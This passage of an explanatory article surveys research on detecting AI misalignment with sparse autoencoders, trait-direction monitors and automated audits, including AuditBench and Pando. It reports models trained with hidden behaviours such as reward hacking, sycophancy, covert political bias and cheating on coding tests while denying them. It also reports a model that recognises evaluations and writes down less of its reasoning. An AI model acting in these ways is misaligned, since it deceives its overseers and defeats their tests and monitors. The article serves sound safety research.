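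But the toxic persona feature activated fairly weakly in models fine-tuned on human-written answers, even though some of these models gave malicious responses. The models also produced a lot of garbled text, and Wang and colleagues think a different process caused the malicious responses. Even so, monitoring only this feature would have missed the models that gave them.

### Finding the feature without the test

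Wang and colleagues found the feature only after they knew about the misbehavior. They used the same 44 prompts to rank the features and to measure the effects of steering. To make the search more realistic, they repeated the ranking using only examples from the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature now ranked 58th, and three features for sarcasm ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. Two of the original ten features were not in the top 1,000.

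A person could read 100 descriptions in an afternoon, so someone who had never seen the misbehavior could have come across these four features. But they would have had to recognize which ones mattered, and Wang and colleagues don't know how well anyone could do this without a test to measure the effects of steering. A feature for satirical bad advice might seem to describe the training data rather than signal misbehavior on other topics. The study therefore only partly supports the claim that features can reveal a problem before anyone has thought of a test for it.

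An SAE may also lack the right feature. Templeton and colleagues say their set of features is incomplete, and about 65% of the features in their largest SAE never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

### Following the signal through training

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested the third sense of "before" directly. They chose seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait *t*, they ran a model with instructions to show the trait and with instructions to show its opposite. The difference between the average activations, **h**<sup>+</sup> and **h**<sup>−</sup>, gave a direction:

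$$\mathbf{d}_t=\frac{\mathbf{h}^+-\mathbf{h}^-}{\lVert\mathbf{h}^+-\mathbf{h}^-\rVert}$$

Every ten steps of fine-tuning, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction since the start:

$$\Delta s_t=(\mathbf{h}_{\text{now}}-\mathbf{h}_{\text{start}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_t$$

They used fine-tuning runs on four datasets to learn how these seven numbers relate to the rate of misaligned answers, then tested the resulting monitor on three other datasets. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. There were 468 checkpoints from four models with seven to nine billion parameters, and 217 of them were dangerous:

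| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| SAE features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The seven directions were very accurate but rarely gave early warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor fired before the behavior crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterward in four. On average, it fired 0.4 training steps early. It was about 3.3 steps early on risky financial advice, which implies that it was about 2.5 steps late on the other dataset that made models dangerous. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor mainly for deciding when to run fuller behavioral tests, since it takes little compute. All five of its false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, so they might also count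 as early warnings.

The SAE features did much worse, but an SAE like OpenAI's might still do better. Nghiem and colleagues trained new SAEs on small models and used them to predict misalignment in general, whereas Wang and colleagues picked out individual features by their effects.

The monitor also depended on known failures. When Nghiem and colleagues removed the most informative dangerous datasets from the data used to set it up, it missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. When they applied the monitor unadjusted to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed all the dangerous checkpoints. Adjusting it on that model's fine-tuning runs reduced the misses to 16.4%.

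Behavioral tests can also catch emergent misalignment during training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested checkpoints every five training steps as models learned to write insecure code. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. Developers could therefore stop training in time without looking inside the model, if they already knew which behavior to test for.

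### Audits of hidden behavior

An audit is a stricter test of discovery, because the investigators don't know what they are looking for. In a 2025 study from Anthropic, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and then challenged four teams to find it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams succeeded. According to Wang and colleagues, some teams used SAEs to identify the problem and trace it to the training data.

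This shows that people with SAEs among their tools can find an unfamiliar problem, but not that they needed the SAEs. Four teams are too few to compare methods, and people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer.

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviors. The agent, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. Each condition had 16 audits per model:

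| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues varied pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Model continues answers that the tool has begun | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automatic behavioral tester | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used another language model to generate many different prompts, and none required access to the audited model's internals. SAEs gave little benefit on any group of models. Internal tools as a group helped most on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had weaker training against admitting it. They raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against admitting the behavior, internal tools did slightly worse than chat alone.

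SAEs did help in one case. Some of the models were skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For one such model, the agent found this behavior in one of 16 audits by chatting and in eight of 16 with SAE features, which pointed it toward AI policy. With two of the behavioral tools, it found the behavior in 15 of 16.

In another case, the model was cheating on programming problems by writing code that produced only the expected test results. The active SAE features included some described as responding to the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a useful clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not find the cheating. An accurate description is useful only if the investigator can use it to ask the right question, and Sheshadri and colleagues call the failure to do so a "tool-to-agent gap".

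### What internal tools add to ordinary examples

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, removed much of this difficulty by using a task closer to NLI. They trained 720 copies of a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to answer yes or no based on ten pieces of information, such as a car's color, age and horsepower. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of these pieces, so the researchers knew the possible cues and the correct description of each model.

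A language model received ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and tried to predict its other decisions. Zhong and colleagues also varied whether they had trained the models to explain their decisions accurately, misleadingly or not at all:

| Information besides the ten decisions | No training in explanation | Accurate explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
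| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

RelP uses gradients to estimate how much each piece of information affects the answer. It improved predictions in every condition, while SAE features did not improve them in any. When the models' explanations of their own behavior were accurate, asking the models worked best.

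Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much any internal tool can help. Let *Y* be the model's answer to a new input *X*, *D* the decisions already seen, *V* the model's explanation and *W* the tool's output. The best possible gain in accuracy from adding *W* satisfies

$$\text{gain}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

where *I* measures how much *W* reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has everything else. If the model's explanation already determines the answer, *I* is zero and no internal tool can improve the prediction. This is why a comparison needs a strong behavioral baseline. Otherwise, a tool can get credit for information that anyone could have obtained by asking.

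The SAE features failed because they didn't separate what a model used from what it merely encoded. Scores based on them were no better than chance at distinguishing the information in a model's rule from other information, with an AUC of about 0.50. The gradient methods scored above 0.79. However, Zhong and colleagues used existing SAEs made for Gemma 2, which may have had no features for rules that the models learned afterward.

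### The case against SAEs, and the replies

These results support the skeptics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that current internal tools have not clearly helped AI agents that investigate other models. In earlier tests on known concepts, Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes gave no overall advantage over ordinary classifiers.

Part of the weakness may be that investigators don't yet use the tools well. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between tools and agents to narrow as agents improve. Zhong and colleagues tried to close it by having an AI research agent spend about 25 hours improving their method. The agent tried 78 variants, some using SAE features, but raised accuracy by only one or two points over RelP and found no new source of useful information. For these models, at least, the weakness seems to lie in the tools' output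 as well as in how agents use it.

Wang and colleagues offer a better defense of SAEs. They write that the features immediately suggested hypotheses to test and let them work faster than simpler methods would have. Neither benchmark measures this benefit very well. Pando starts with a known list of possible cues, and AuditBench measures whether an agent finds the answer within a fixed budget, not whether a researcher learns something useful along the way.

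Planted behaviors may also differ from those that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results can vary with how researchers implant a behavior and may not transfer to natural ones. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), the J-lens revealed less about a planted gender bias in models that kept more of their original chat quality (correlation −0.40), and more about a planted race bias in models that were more accurate on their trained task (0.49). Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually clear traces, so internal tools might do even worse on natural problems.

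Features can also become less reliable on unfamiliar text. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that researchers found in chat conversations but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), a monitor based on SAE features raised false alarms on 1% of familiar inputs, 3% of inputs with new content and 4% of reworded ones, while a handwritten sentence parser raised none. Raising an alarm only when both methods flagged an input removed the false alarms without causing any misses, so a feature can be useful alongside a simple check even if it performs worse alone.

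### When models recognize a test

The best argument for continuing to develop tools that examine a model's internals may be that behavioral tests are becoming harder to trust. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, its good answers are weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere. The AI news publication Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, mentioned being evaluated much more often in its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Astra also wrote down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so it may have recognized more tests than it mentioned.

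Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that tested the model before its release, concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety testing, also cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

Internal readings might avoid this problem because they don't depend on what the model writes. Nghiem and colleagues used activations instead of answers partly for this reason, though they left the study of models that recognize tests to future work. But researchers still need prompts to produce the activations. Wang and colleagues' features separated misaligned from aligned models better on the 44 test prompts than on unrelated ones. If a model's activations also change when it recognizes a test, a reassuring internal reading could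 be as misleading as the model's answers.
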